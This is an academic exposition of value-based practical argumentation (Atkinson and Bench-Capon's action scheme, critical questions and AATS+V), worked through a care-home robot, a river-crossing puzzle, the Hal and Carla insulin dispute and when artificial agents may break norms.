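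### Persuading someone and deciding together

In a persuasion dialogue, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain, the listener's ranking of values decides the outcome, since people accept only what their own priorities support. *Agreeing to Differ* models this as a game in which a defender states a claim, a challenger attacks it, and they take turns answering each other. Only the challenger may declare that one value outranks another, and must then keep to that preference. A challenger with no other commitments can choose whatever ranking defeats the claim, so the defender can be sure of winning only if the claim is objectively acceptable.

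Suppose a manager who ranks privacy first wants to persuade the resident's daughter, who ranks health first, that the bedroom door should be shut. The daughter raises Risk. The manager can answer with Camera, even though she rejects that argument under her own ranking. Bench-Capon holds that this need not be insincere, because the speaker believes the claim on other grounds. But the daughter has agreed to a shut door with a camera behind it, so the manager misleads her by shutting the door without one. An agent that persuades people this way has to keep track of the arguments that persuaded them as well as the claim they accepted.

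When a listener makes claims of her own, they can limit how she ranks the values. If the daughter wants the camera, she must rank health above privacy, because otherwise Door defeats Camera. She can then no longer use Risk to keep the door open, because Camera defeats Risk. Bench-Capon describes a common tactic of this kind, in which a speaker learns people's priorities from an uncontroversial question and then shows that those priorities lead to a more debatable conclusion.

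In a deliberation dialogue, nobody has the right to set the ranking, so the parties must find one they can all accept. Suppose the treasury ranks the values as in the first row of the table and a civil liberties group ranks them as in the fourth. The treasury wants cameras and the group wants education. Both rank life second, so they might compromise by moving it to first place. But that brings back the tie, and to break it they must choose between freedom and the budget, which was their original disagreement.

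## Where do the arguments and their values come from?

A value-based framework starts from a finished list of arguments, each tagged with a value. In the care-home case, a person has to think of Tell and Silence, and later Nurse, and decide which value each one serves. A robot alone on a night shift would have to build such arguments itself, from what it knows about the situation and what its actions would do. Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon, colleagues at Liverpool, worked out how a program could do this. Their method gives the program a template for reasons to act and a map of possible events, which it uses to fill in the template.

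### A template for reasons to act

Aristotle tried to write reasoning about action as a kind of deduction, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss a modern version by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. In it, a man has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train would get him there, so he decides to catch it. Even if both premises are true, catching the 2.30 may be a bad idea, because an earlier train would be safer or because the trip would make him miss something he cares about more.

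Douglas Walton, a theorist of argumentation, addressed this with argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, each with a standard list of critical questions. If the premises hold, the conclusion stands until someone raises a question that its defender cannot answer. For arguments of the form "G is my goal and A would achieve it, so I should do A", Walton asked whether something else would achieve G, whether A is possible, whether there are other goals to consider and whether A has other consequences. But if someone answers the first question with a rival action, the template gives no basis for preferring one action to the other, because it leaves out why anyone wants G.

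Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, build on Walton's account, and Atkinson's scheme adds the missing reason. An argument built on it names five things:

- R, the situation as it stands
- A, the proposed action
- S, the situation that A would lead to
- G, the goal that S would achieve
- V, the value that achieving G would serve.

For Tell, R is that the resident has fallen and nobody is looking after her, and A is messaging her daughter. S is everything that would change as a result: the daughter would know, she would leave work early, and a doctor would examine her mother. G is the part of S that matters, the examination, and V is health. Separating S, G and V lets people say exactly where they disagree. One person may doubt that the daughter would call a doctor, while another agrees that she would but thinks an examination would do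 the resident no good.

The negative form of the scheme recommends an action to avoid new circumstances that would demote a value. Silence has this form: the robot should say nothing, to avoid a state in which the daughter knows about the fall, because reaching that state would demote privacy.

In *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, Christian Kock objects that a burden of proof passing back and forth is a poor description of arguments about proposals, since there are usually good reasons on both sides at once. Value-based argumentation can accommodate much of this objection. A home that ranks health first accepts Breach as a good reason and still tells the daughter. A burden of proof fits better when the objection is factual, for instance that the resident never fell.

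### Seventeen ways to object

Atkinson listed sixteen critical questions, and she and Bench-Capon later added one about other agents. The table groups the questions by what they challenge and keeps their usual numbers.

| Challenge to | Questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as believed (1)? Are they possible (12)? Is the action possible (13)? |
| The consequences | Will the action have the stated consequences (2)? Are those possible (14)? Will they bring about the goal (3)? Can the goal be realised at all (15)? Does it promote the value (4)? Is the value a legitimate one (16)? |
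| The choice among alternatives | Would another action have the same consequences (5), realise the same goal (6) or promote the same value (7)? Does this action rule out one that would promote another value (11)? |
| The side effects | Does the action also demote the value it is meant to promote (8)? Does it demote another value (9)? Does it promote another value (10)? |
| The other agents | Will they do their part (17)? |

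Question 10 is a way to challenge the motive for an action that has an extra benefit, though the benefit itself is no reason against the action. If telling the daughter also spares the staff a night of checking on the resident, someone may ask whether the robot is really acting for the resident's health.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, also sort the questions by when an agent should settle them. Eight (2 to 4 and 12 to 16) concern how to describe the problem, and two (1 and 17) concern what the situation is and what the other agents will do. Agents who agree on the answers to these ten will produce the same arguments. They can still disagree over the remaining seven, which compare actions and are where the ranking of values is used.

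### A map of what could happen

To generate arguments, a program needs a description of what each action would lead to. Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had published a suitable one in 2005, the action-based alternating transition system, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon added values to it. The result, an AATS+V, has these parts:

- Q is a finite set of states, one of which, q0, is the initial state.
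- Ag is a set of agents, each with its own set of actions.
- A joint action contains one action from every agent, all performed together. The agents need not be cooperating.
- The precondition function ρ gives, for each action, the states in which an agent can perform it.
- The transition function τ gives the state τ(q, j) that results from joint action j in state q. It has no result for joint actions that are impossible in q.
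- Φ is a set of basic propositions, and π(q) is the set of those that are true in state q.
- V is a set of values, and δ(q, q′, v) marks the step from q to q′ as promoting (+), demoting (–) or neutral (=) for the value v.

The robot's case needs two propositions, "informed" (the daughter knows about the fall) and "cared for" (a doctor or nurse is looking after the resident). Both are false at the start. The robot can tell the daughter or stay silent, and the daughter, if she hears, can call a doctor or do nothing. Her response comes after the robot's message, but one joint action can cover both. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat an offer and its reply in a bargaining game the same way in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*.

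| Joint action | Robot | Daughter | True afterwards | Health | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | tells | calls a doctor if told | informed, cared for | + | – |
| j2 | tells | lets it go | informed | = | – |
| j3 | stays silent | calls a doctor if told | neither | = | = |
| j4 | stays silent | lets it go | neither | = | = |

Tell now becomes a set of conditions that a program can check. In state qx both propositions are false, and in state qy both are true.

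- The initial state q0 is qx.
- The robot's part in j1 is to tell.
- τ(qx, j1) = qy.
- "Cared for" is in π(qy) but not in π(qx).
- δ(qx, qy, health) is +.

The critical questions become conditions too. Here are three of them.

- Question 9, about demoting another value, yields an objection if δ(qx, qy, w) is – for some value w other than health. Privacy meets the condition, and the objection is Breach.
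- Question 17, about the other agents, yields an objection if another joint action contains the same action by the robot but leads to a different state. Here j2 does.
- Question 1, about the facts, yields an objection if q0 ≠ qx and q0 is not in ρ(tell). That is, the robot is really in some other state, and it cannot tell the daughter there.

The last condition is too narrow. Suppose a nurse is already with the resident and the robot doesn't know. The robot is wrong about which state it is in, but it can still send the message, so the condition produces no objection. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead require that the circumstances an argument relies on hold in every state the agent might be in, as far as it knows. A robot that cannot rule out a nurse's visit therefore cannot assume that nobody is looking after the resident.

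### When the other agent lets it go

Strictly speaking, Tell is an argument for j1, and the robot controls only half of j1. If the daughter does nothing, the result is j2, in which the resident loses her privacy and gains nothing. Even a home that ranks health far above privacy has no reason to want j2.

The objection that the daughter *could* let it go is too easy to make, since other people could do almost anything. *Taking the Long View* therefore requires the objector to show why she would, with an argument that succeeds under her own ranking of values. Perhaps she would have to leave work, and she puts her job first. *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, by Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney, implements this kind of exchange in a Java program. The program generates arguments for both agents and uses the other agent's arguments to test whether an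 objection succeeds.

However, the robot may not know how the daughter ranks her values. *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* avoids guessing by evaluating all the joint actions that include the robot's own action together. Telling her can promote health and is certain to demote privacy, and the robot can compare the two if it has a probability that she will act and a weight for each value. If the home counts the gain in health as three times the loss of privacy, telling her is worthwhile when the chance that she calls a doctor is above one in three. The home no longer has to know her priorities, but it now needs a probability and numerical weights, which ranking the values was supposed to make unnecessary.

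Agents that reason about each other can also get stuck. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, describe two trains waiting at opposite ends of a tunnel, where moving promotes progress and a crash demotes safety. If both rank safety first, each has an argument for moving but a stronger objection that the other might move too, so both wait forever. The ranking alone doesn't determine which train should go first. A signal would solve this, as would a difference in what the trains count as progress. If the eastbound train counts entering the tunnel as progress only when the westbound train is clear of it, and the westbound train knows this, the westbound train can safely go.

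### Why values belong to changes

Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach values to steps between states rather than to states, because the same end can be a gain, a loss or neither, depending on where one started. In their example, having 100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before. In the care home, if the nurse is already there, "cared for" is true before and after the robot tells the daughter, so δ gives = for health. A robot that knows about the nurse's visit therefore never generates the argument Tell, whereas Bench-Capon's framework needed a separate argument, Nurse, to defeat it.

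Sometimes even the two states are not enough to determine which values are promoted. Suppose Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. They end up with the same fish whichever of them goes, but only Tom's going promotes pleasure. *Taking the Long View* adds a second function that marks the joint action itself.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon later criticized the early version of their formalism for leaving the marks unexplained. They replaced the marks with rules, such as "a step demotes privacy if the daughter did not know before it and does after it". With rules, people can argue about what serves a value as well as how much it matters. In one example, Mary and Jane are each offered a job abroad that would bring money and fame but take them away from their partners. Jane's happiness depends on success, while Mary's depends on living in the same country as her partner. Even if they rank happiness,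 money and relationships in the same order, Jane goes and Mary stays. A ranking of values cannot show this difference, but Mary can ask Jane whether she will really be happy living so far away.

Someone also has to choose the list of values. Some researchers have started from general theories, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs or Schwartz's theory of basic values. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that general theories often fit particular problems poorly, and modellers commonly write a new list for each problem.

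### The farmer and the river

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the whole method with an old puzzle. A farmer has to get a chicken, a bag of seeds and a dog across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. If he leaves them alone together, the chicken will eat the seeds or the dog will eat the chicken.

He cares most about keeping the chicken and the seeds. Progress ranks second. He promotes it by carrying something to the far bank and demotes it by staying put or returning to a position he has already been in. Carrying something back to the near bank is a lesser setback and ranks below progress. Friendship, which he promotes by travelling with the dog, ranks last. At each point he compares only the moves open to him.

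1. He takes the chicken over. Every other move loses something or gets him nowhere.
2. He rows back alone, because taking the chicken back would repeat a position.
3. He takes the dog over. The seeds would be just as much progress, but the dog is company.
4. He takes the chicken back. This is a setback, but the other moves lose the chicken or repeat a position.
5. He takes the seeds over.
6. He rows back alone.
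7. He takes the chicken over, and they all go home.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that "no look ahead is needed". The farmer never looks ahead, but some foresight is built into his values. At step 4 he makes a backward move because avoiding a setback ranks below avoiding repetition, and the survey justifies that order on the grounds that such a move "might be on a solution path". The penalty for repetition also stops him from rowing the chicken back and forth endlessly, much as a search program avoids loops by keeping a list of the positions it has visited.

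The solution also depends on the lowest-ranked values. Suppose the farmer values the dog's company more than he minds a setback. Steps 1 to 5 stay the same. At step 6 he brings the dog back instead of rowing alone, which leads to a new position, and then he takes the chicken over. Now he is on the far bank with the chicken and the seeds. If he rows back alone, the chicken eats the seeds. If he takes either of them back, he both repeats a position and suffers a setback. Staying put is the least bad move from then on, so he never gets home. A farmer who looked a few moves ahead would have left the dog on the far bank.

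The penalty for repetition does not quite fit the formal definition either. Bringing the dog back at step 6 leads to a new position if the farmer took the dog over at step 3, but to an old one if he took the seeds. The function δ depends only on the states before and after a step, so it must give the step the same mark in both cases. To distinguish them, the modeller would have to include the farmer's past positions in each state, which greatly increases the number of states.

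In later work, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the one-step view as a limitation. In a chess example from *Taking the Long View*, a player can force a draw at once, or choose a safe line that keeps the draw available and wins if the opponent makes a mistake. Judged by the next position alone, the safe line only wastes time. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore add reasons for moves that make a gain possible on the following turn, and against moves that risk a loss. Chorley and colleagues' program checks whether everything that can follow the intended state is worse than the starting point, which requires following the possible moves to the end, or to a cut-off if they never end.

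### What the map costs

Building an AATS+V is harder than finding the arguments in it. Once its states and steps are in a database, simple queries can find every step out of the current state that promotes a value, along with the objections to taking that step.

Each true-or-false proposition doubles the number of possible states. The robot's two propositions give four states, ten would give 1,024, and twenty would give more than a million. Many of these may be impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to work out which. Small corrections also add many states. In a model of two diabetics and one supply of insulin, each person could be in six states, which made 36 for the pair. Refinements such as whether the chemist was open raised this to sixteen each, or 256 for the pair.

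There can also be up to 2ⁿ joint actions when n agents have two actions each. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reduce this number by grouping joint actions in which the reasoning agent takes the same action and the resulting state is the same. For example, someone deciding whether to avoid tax needs to know whether too many others will do so, but not which ones. The grouping does not reduce the number of states.

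Even a small decision can require a modeller to specify many details by hand. In *A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation*, Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne model a head of department who can afford to send two of three students to conferences. They record whether each student is attending, has written a paper and has been to a conference before, along with a budget of zero to three units. This gives 2,048 possible combinations, of which their diagram shows about a dozen. The head may also be unsure which students have written a paper, which gives seven possible starting points. Nawab and colleagues suggest keeping only the arguments that succeed from all seven, but in the example the head asks the students whether they have written one.

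They also write the rules for the values by hand. Their third student has no paper, but she is an excellent networker who would probably impress people. One of the values is esteem, which they describe as the reputation a department gains when an impressive person makes an impact at a conference. But under their rule, a student promotes esteem only if she attends, has been to a conference before and has written a paper. Sending the networker without a paper therefore counts only towards her own happiness, and no ranking of the values can give her credit for her networking. The modellers could add one proposition per student for whether he or she is good with people, but three more propositions would multiply the number of combinations by eight.

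## What does the method say about Hal, Carla and the insulin?

In 2002 Bench-Capon wrote out by hand the arguments in a well-known moral dispute about two diabetics, Hal and Carla. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008), Atkinson and Bench-Capon generated arguments for the same dispute from a map of states and actions. The two versions reach different conclusions about whether a man without money may take what he needs to stay alive, and both are small enough to check on paper.

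The dispute comes from *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but he gets in and uses some of her insulin. The dispute is over whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything.

Coleman thought Hal was justified, but only if he was prepared to compensate Carla. He compared the taking to a contract made after the event. George Christie, a law professor at Duke University, disagreed in a book published in 2000. As Bench-Capon reports it, Christie argued that Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty, and that he therefore has no duty to pay even when he can.

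Christie's later account is harder on Hal. In *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, Christie (2006) grants that the law would make Hal pay for what he used, but thinks his moral debt depends on circumstances, since Hal may be penniless and Carla a billionaire. He also doubts that Hal has a moral right to take the insulin at all. Christie thinks that if Carla came home and refused to let Hal take it, she could lawfully use reasonable force to stop him. He adds that society could not tolerate hungry people taking other people's food.

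In Christie's retelling of Coleman's story, Hal first makes sure that he is leaving Carla enough insulin for her own daily dose. Without that detail, Hal may be putting Carla's life at risk too, so the conflict is no longer just between his life and her property.

### Six arguments in one graph

Bench-Capon's 2002 version drops the detail. It has two values, life and property, and six arguments.

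| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a: Hal may use Carla's property to save his life | Life | d, f |
| b: Hal is justified only if he compensates Carla by replacing the insulin | Property | a, e |
| c: Hal may take it even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty | Life | b |
| d: Poverty is no defence to theft, even for someone starving who steals food | Property | c |
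| e: Hal endangers Carla's life by using her insulin | Life | a |
| f: Nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's | Life | c |

If life ranks above property, b's attacks on a and e fail, and so does d's attack on c. Nothing then defeats e, which defeats a. Once a is rejected, nothing defeats d or f. Argument f defeats c, the only attacker of b, so b is accepted too. The accepted set is {b, d, e, f}.

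If property ranks above life, c's attack on b and a's attack on d both fail. The audience accepts b and d, and b defeats both a and e. That removes the only attacker of f, and d and f defeat c. The accepted set is {b, d, f}.

So b, d and f are objectively acceptable, e is subjectively acceptable, and a and c are indefensible. The agreement on b follows from the result about circles of attacks. Arguments e, a, f, c and b form a circle, and b, the only property argument in it, comes after four life arguments in a row. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it, whether life or property is ranked first. He adds that it seems fair for the insulin's owner to have the first claim on it.

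However, an audience that puts life first accepts both b and e, so the danger to Carla still counts against Hal even if he replaces the insulin. That is odd, because replacing it would end the danger. It happens because b combines a demand for payment, which does concern property, with the factual point that Carla is safe once she has new insulin. All of b is assigned the value of property, so for this audience the factual point cannot defeat e, which is based on life.

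The same problem has a stranger effect in Bench-Capon's 2003 version, which splits the arguments slightly differently. Once he adds the danger to Carla, only audiences that rank property above life accept that Hal may take the insulin to save his life. For everyone else, compensating Carla does not answer the objection that Hal has put her in danger. Bench-Capon then restores a fact from Coleman's version, that Carla has plenty of insulin. This defeats the objection under every ranking, so everyone agrees that Hal may take the insulin. Only those who put property first also make him pay, as Coleman would.

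The 2002 paper removes the danger differently, by supposing that Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic. Argument e then disappears. If life comes first, nothing defeats a, and a defeats d and f. With d and f defeated, c is accepted and defeats b, so the accepted set is {a, c} and Hal may take the insulin without paying. If property comes first, the set is still {b, d, f}, so no argument is objectively acceptable any more.

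Bench-Capon is uneasy about {a, c}, because it seems to license a starving person to steal food from anyone who is not starving. He therefore adds three more arguments:

- g: some other diabetic may depend on the pharmacist's stock. This attacks a.
- h: she is well stocked and can meet any likely demand. This attacks g.
- k: Hal cannot know that, since she may have let her stock run down. This attacks h.

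Nothing attacks k, so h is defeated, and b, d and f are again objectively acceptable. Bench-Capon regards this as the reasonable position. But k shows only that Hal doesn't know how much insulin there is, and in the graph this has the same effect as proof that there is too little.

### Four starting points

The 2008 version separates situations that the 2002 graph combines. At the start, Hal has no insulin and no time to buy any, while Carla has a supply. Each of them may or may not have money, which gives four possible starting states. If Hal does nothing, he dies. If he takes Carla's insulin, he can compensate her by buying her more if he has money, and she can buy more herself if she has money. If neither of them replaces it, she dies.

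The values are life and freedom, each held separately for each person, so Hal's life and Carla's life are different values. Freedom means being able to act, and a person loses it by running out of money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that nobody ranks a person's freedom above that same person's life, since people must be alive to use their freedom. But Hal may rank his own freedom above Carla's life.

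The argument scheme and its critical questions produce thirteen arguments. Five are about facts, such as whether Carla has money. The ones that matter most for Hal's decision are these:

- Take (Hal's life): Hal should take the insulin, because otherwise he will die.
- Danger (Carla's life): if Carla has no money, Hal should leave it, because otherwise she will die. This attacks Take.
- Cost (Carla's freedom): if only Carla has money, Hal should leave it, because replacing it would use up her money. This attacks Take.
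- Pay (Carla's life and freedom): Hal should take it and compensate Carla, so that she lives and keeps her money. This attacks Danger and Buy.
- Buy (Carla's life, and Hal's freedom if he has money): Hal should take it and Carla should buy more. This attacks Danger and, if Hal has money, Pay.
- Keep (Hal's freedom): Hal should take it and not compensate her, so that he keeps his money. This attacks Pay.

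Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that Keep attacks Buy, but their results follow only if Keep attacks Pay. They also give Pay and Buy two values each, which the definition of a VAF does not allow, and settle the conflict between the two arguments by the value that Pay and Buy do not share.

When neither Hal nor Carla has money, Carla cannot buy insulin and Hal cannot compensate her, so these facts defeat both Buy and Pay. Nothing then counters Danger, and Take survives only if Hal's life ranks above Carla's. When only Carla has money, that fact defeats Danger, and the remaining objection is Cost. When only Hal has money, Buy fails, and only Pay can counter Danger. When both have money, Danger fails, and Pay and Buy differ only in whose money should be spent.

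| Who has money | Hal should take the insulin if he ranks | He should compensate if he ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | his life above Carla's life | (he cannot) |
| Only Carla | his life above Carla's freedom | (he cannot) |
| Only Hal | his life above Carla's freedom | Carla's life above his freedom |
| Both | his life above Carla's freedom | Carla's freedom above his own |

### Five ways to rank two people

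Because the values belong to people, a ranking also shows how much Hal cares about Carla compared with himself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon pick out five rankings, and what Hal does under each follows from the conditions above.

| Hal's ranking, highest first | Neither has money | Only Carla | Only Hal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | Take | Take | Take, don't pay | Take, don't pay |
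| Self-interested: his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | Take | Take | Take and pay | Take, don't pay |
| Morally correct: both lives equally, then both freedoms equally | Leave | Take | Take and pay | Take, may pay |
| Noble: her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | Leave | Take | Take and pay | Take and pay |
| Sacrificial: her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | Leave | Leave | Take only if he pays | Take only if he pays |

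These rankings let them separate senses of "should" that everyday speech mixes up. The selfish ranking determines what Hal should do prudentially, as in "you should wear a coat". The ranking that treats him and Carla alike determines what he should do morally. They argue that what the law should tell him must also come from the equal ranking, because a just law treats citizens equally.

Under the equal ranking, Hal should leave the insulin when neither has money, and this result depends on how the method handles ties. One of the two will die whatever he does. Danger attacks Take, and the attack succeeds because the two lives rank equally. But Take does not attack Danger, even though Hal would die if he acted on Danger, just as Carla would die if he acted on Take. If the modeller added that attack, both attacks would succeed, and there would be two preferred extensions, one leading to Hal's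 death and the other to Carla's.

Two preferred extensions would also fit Atkinson and Bench-Capon's reason for ranking the lives equally. They say that someone considering the problem in the abstract does not know whether she will turn out to be Hal or Carla. Such a person has no reason to prefer either death, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat a lawmaker as indifferent between the two when they discuss legislation. Bench-Capon argued in 2002 that Carla should have the insulin because it is hers, but the 2008 model has no value of property that could support this argument.

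People whose lives rank equally may face unequal risks. In a version of the case in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin and Carla has a 0.1 chance, and Hal replaces her insulin after a delivery. When their interests rank equally, the planning program selects stealing because Hal is in greater danger, though it still registers a moral dilemma. A ranking of values cannot account for this difference in risk, since both people stand to lose the same value.

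### Why the two versions disagree

The 2002 graph supports taking the insulin only if Hal replaces it, so he must leave it if he has no money. In the 2008 model, Hal takes it even without money whenever Carla can afford more, unless his value ranking is sacrificial.

The main reason is that the 2002 graph has no argument about Carla buying more insulin herself. If a modeller adds this as a fact that attacks e, then e is defeated and the results are the same as when Carla was a pharmacist. An audience that puts life first accepts a and c, so Hal may take the insulin without paying, as in the 2008 model.

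An audience that puts property first would still insist on payment, but no audience in the 2008 model can do so on grounds of ownership. In the model, Hal harms no value merely by entering Carla's house and taking her insulin. Apart from endangering her life, the worst this can do is use up her money. Someone who thinks theft is wrong even when the owner can easily replace what she lost therefore has no argument to make. The model also doesn't cover Christie's question of what happens if Carla comes home and refuses, because refusing is not one of her actions.

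The answer also depends on which actions Hal can choose from. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) uses the same example to illustrate a system for choosing actions, but gives Hal only two options, taking the insulin or not. This leaves out the choice of whether to pay.

The 2008 model also corrects the oddity in the 2002 graph, where Hal could not remove the danger by replacing the insulin if life came first. In the 2008 model, Pay serves Carla's life as well as her freedom, so it defeats Danger even when life comes first.

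Finally, the 2002 graph has a single value of life, so no audience can rank Hal's life above Carla's. It resembles the equal ranking of 2008 and treats ties the same way. Argument e defeats a because both serve life, and a does not attack e. If a did attack e, an audience that put life first would have two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {b, d, e, f}. It would no longer have to accept b, and Bench-Capon's main result for the case, that everyone must agree on replacement, would no longer hold.

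### What Hal does not know

Hal knows whether he has money, but he cannot tell whether Carla does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore say that a ranking justifies an action only if the action belongs to every preferred extension under that ranking in every state Hal might be in.

If Hal has money, the equal ranking supports taking the insulin whether or not Carla has money too. It also requires him to compensate her if she has no money, but leaves this open if she has some. Hal could justify never compensating her only with the selfish ranking, which puts his own money above her life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that he should take the insulin and pay.

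If Hal has no money, under the equal ranking he should take the insulin if Carla can replace it and leave it if she cannot. Since he does not know which is the case, the ranking does not justify either action. He can justify taking it in both cases by ranking his life above hers, but he can justify leaving it in both cases only by ranking her money above his life. If he leaves it and she turns out to have money, he will have died unnecessarily. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it "impossibly demanding" to expect him to leave it. They call taking the insulin excusable but not morally correct, because Carla may die as a result.

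They label actions according to the rankings that justify them:

- An action that the equal ranking justifies is obligatory.
- If the equal ranking justifies no action, an action is excusable if the self-interested ranking justifies it, praiseworthy if the noble ranking does, and supererogatory, or beyond what morality normally asks, if the sacrificial ranking does.
- An action that only the selfish ranking justifies is prudent but not permissible.

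The labels fit the case better when Hal has no money than when he has some. The equal ranking does not strictly justify paying, because it leaves the matter open when Hal and Carla both have money. The noble ranking does justify it, so paying counts as praiseworthy, a word Atkinson and Bench-Capon reserve for doing more than the minimum morality requires. But only the selfish ranking justifies not paying, so not paying is impermissible, which makes paying the minimum required of Hal.

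The excuse for the Hal without money is also very generous. It rests on the possibility that Carla can afford more insulin, but the model has no probabilities, so a Hal who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she has money gets the same excuse as a Hal who is almost sure of it.

### Four possible laws

Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that people arrive at moral rules by thinking hard about particular cases, then keep the result in a form that is neither too specific nor too general. A rule for each of the four starting states would be too specific, because Hal cannot tell which one he is in. A single rule for all four would ignore whether he has money, which he does know. If he has money, his principle should be to take the insulin and compensate Carla. If he has none, they hold that he may decide either way.

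They then ask what law a State could make if it wanted the best outcome from each starting state and could not favour people in Hal's position or Carla's. When exactly one of them has money, the best outcome is that both live and the money is spent on insulin. The State is indifferent about who dies when neither has money, and about who pays when both do.

| Law | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Hal must take the insulin | He may not compensate Carla when only he has money, and she dies. It also favours Hal when neither has money. |
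| Hal must not take it unless he pays | He dies when only Carla has money, although she could have replaced it. |
| Hal may take it, but must pay if he can | It favours Carla when both have money, because it settles who ends up with less. |
| Hal must take it, and must pay if he can | It favours Hal when neither has money and Carla when both do. |

The law against taking without paying is close to Coleman's position and to the verdict of the 2002 graph. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reject it because it lets Hal die when Carla could easily have bought more insulin. They think an even-handed State can only permit Hal to take the insulin and to pay for it, which leads to the best outcome as long as he is neither selfish nor sacrificial. They say a legislature might still choose the law that allows taking and requires payment from those who can afford it, as a "price worth paying" to stop a selfish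 Hal from letting Carla die. They call this a political decision that depends on how far the State trusts its citizens.

But Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own equal ranking seems to favour that law. Under it, someone in Hal's position loses money that Carla could have spent instead, whereas under mere permission Carla can die when Hal is selfish and only he has money. An audience that ranks life above freedom should find the loss of money easier to accept. Atkinson and Bench-Capon avoid this conclusion because they treat even-handedness as a condition that every law must meet, not as a value that could rank below life.

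### When the State can act

So far the State has only made rules. In *Modelling State Intervention*, Chorley and Bench-Capon make it a third agent that can give a person insulin and fine someone who takes another person's property. The State values its citizens' lives, their freedom and its own finances.

A VAF is not enough for three agents. Some of the arguments are addressed to the State and others to Carla or Hal, and each agent has its own ranking of values, so no single audience can evaluate them all. Chorley and Bench-Capon instead run a simulation in which each agent chooses an action by considering what the others are likely to do.

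The simulation builds on one by Chorley and colleagues that has no State and in which the agents know each other's finances. There, when both citizens are selfish and both have money, Hal takes the insulin and then neither acts. Hal expects Carla to look after herself, and Carla hopes that Hal will pay, since he too has a reason to keep her from falling critically ill. When she becomes critically ill, she buys insulin with her own money, and Hal pays nothing.

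In the version with a State, both citizens are again selfish. Hal takes the insulin in every case and never compensates Carla. The outcome then depends on the State's ranking of values and on who has money.

| The State's ranking, highest first | Neither has money | Only Hal | Only Carla | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, its finances, citizens' freedom | Gives insulin | Fines Hal, gives insulin | Gives insulin | Fines Hal, gives insulin |
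| Lives, citizens' freedom, its finances | Gives insulin | Gives insulin | Gives insulin | Gives insulin |
| Its finances, lives, citizens' freedom | Does nothing, Carla dies | Fines Hal, Carla dies | Carla buys insulin | Fines Hal, Carla buys insulin |

A State that puts lives first can save both people from any starting state, which no law could do in the earlier analysis. One drawback is that Carla never buys insulin when she knows the State will not let her die, even if she can afford it. A State that ranks its finances above its citizens' freedom would rather she paid. It could check whether applicants can afford insulin before giving it to them, but a State that ranks freedom above finances would not want to. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with British prescriptions, which were free until the government decided that people who could afford to pay should do so.

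Carla's strategy is safe only if she knows how the State ranks its values. If she waits for free insulin and the State puts its finances first, she dies even though she could have bought it. The State's help must therefore be predictable, and Chorley and Bench-Capon point out that States normally publish their laws so that citizens know what to expect.

Hal gains nothing by compensating Carla, because the State will keep her alive anyway and the fine costs him no more than compensation would. Atkinson and Bench-Capon worry that a well-meaning State may hold back its citizens' moral sense in this way, since Hal no longer needs to be unselfish to keep Carla alive, as he sometimes would without the State. A larger fine would give him a reason to pay her directly, but only if he has more than enough money. As an alternative, they suggest adding respect for the law to Hal's values. If he ranks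 it high enough, even a selfish Hal compensates Carla. Chorley and Bench-Capon think Hal is probably right not to pay if the State ranks its citizens' freedom above its own finances, because such a State never fines him.

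## When may an agent break a rule?

Hal could treat the law as one more fact about his situation. If taking the insulin meant a fine, he could decide that saving his life was worth it. Designers of artificial agents must decide whether an agent should be able to reason this way about a norm, a rule about what it should or should not do. They can remove the forbidden action from the agent's options, attach a sanction to it, or give the agent the reasons behind the norm and let it choose.

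### Bollards, fines and reasons

A designer removes an action by deleting from the map of states and actions every step that the norm forbids. Electronic institutions, online systems where software agents trade or negotiate, work this way. A well-known early one copied the fish market in Barcelona. Any agent can join, but the system offers it only legal moves. If the map is complete, the designer can prove that no agent will reach the unwanted state.

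Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist at King's College London, argue in *Rules are Made to be Broken* that this is not enough outside closed systems. They compare it to putting bollards at the entrance to a park to keep vehicles out. The bollards make the park safer until someone inside has a heart attack and the ambulance cannot get in.

A sanction leaves the action available but penalizes it. Some sanctions are compensation, like a library fine, and others are deterrents. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* surveys older designs that use sanctions, including agents that weigh the goals a norm would help or hinder against the likely punishment. Bench-Capon and Modgil object that some agents will break the rule in the hope of escaping punishment, while the threat will deter others that have a good reason to break it. The enforcers could waive the penalty,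 but only if they agreed that the violation was justified, and the authorities who jailed Gandhi and Mandela did not agree that theirs were.

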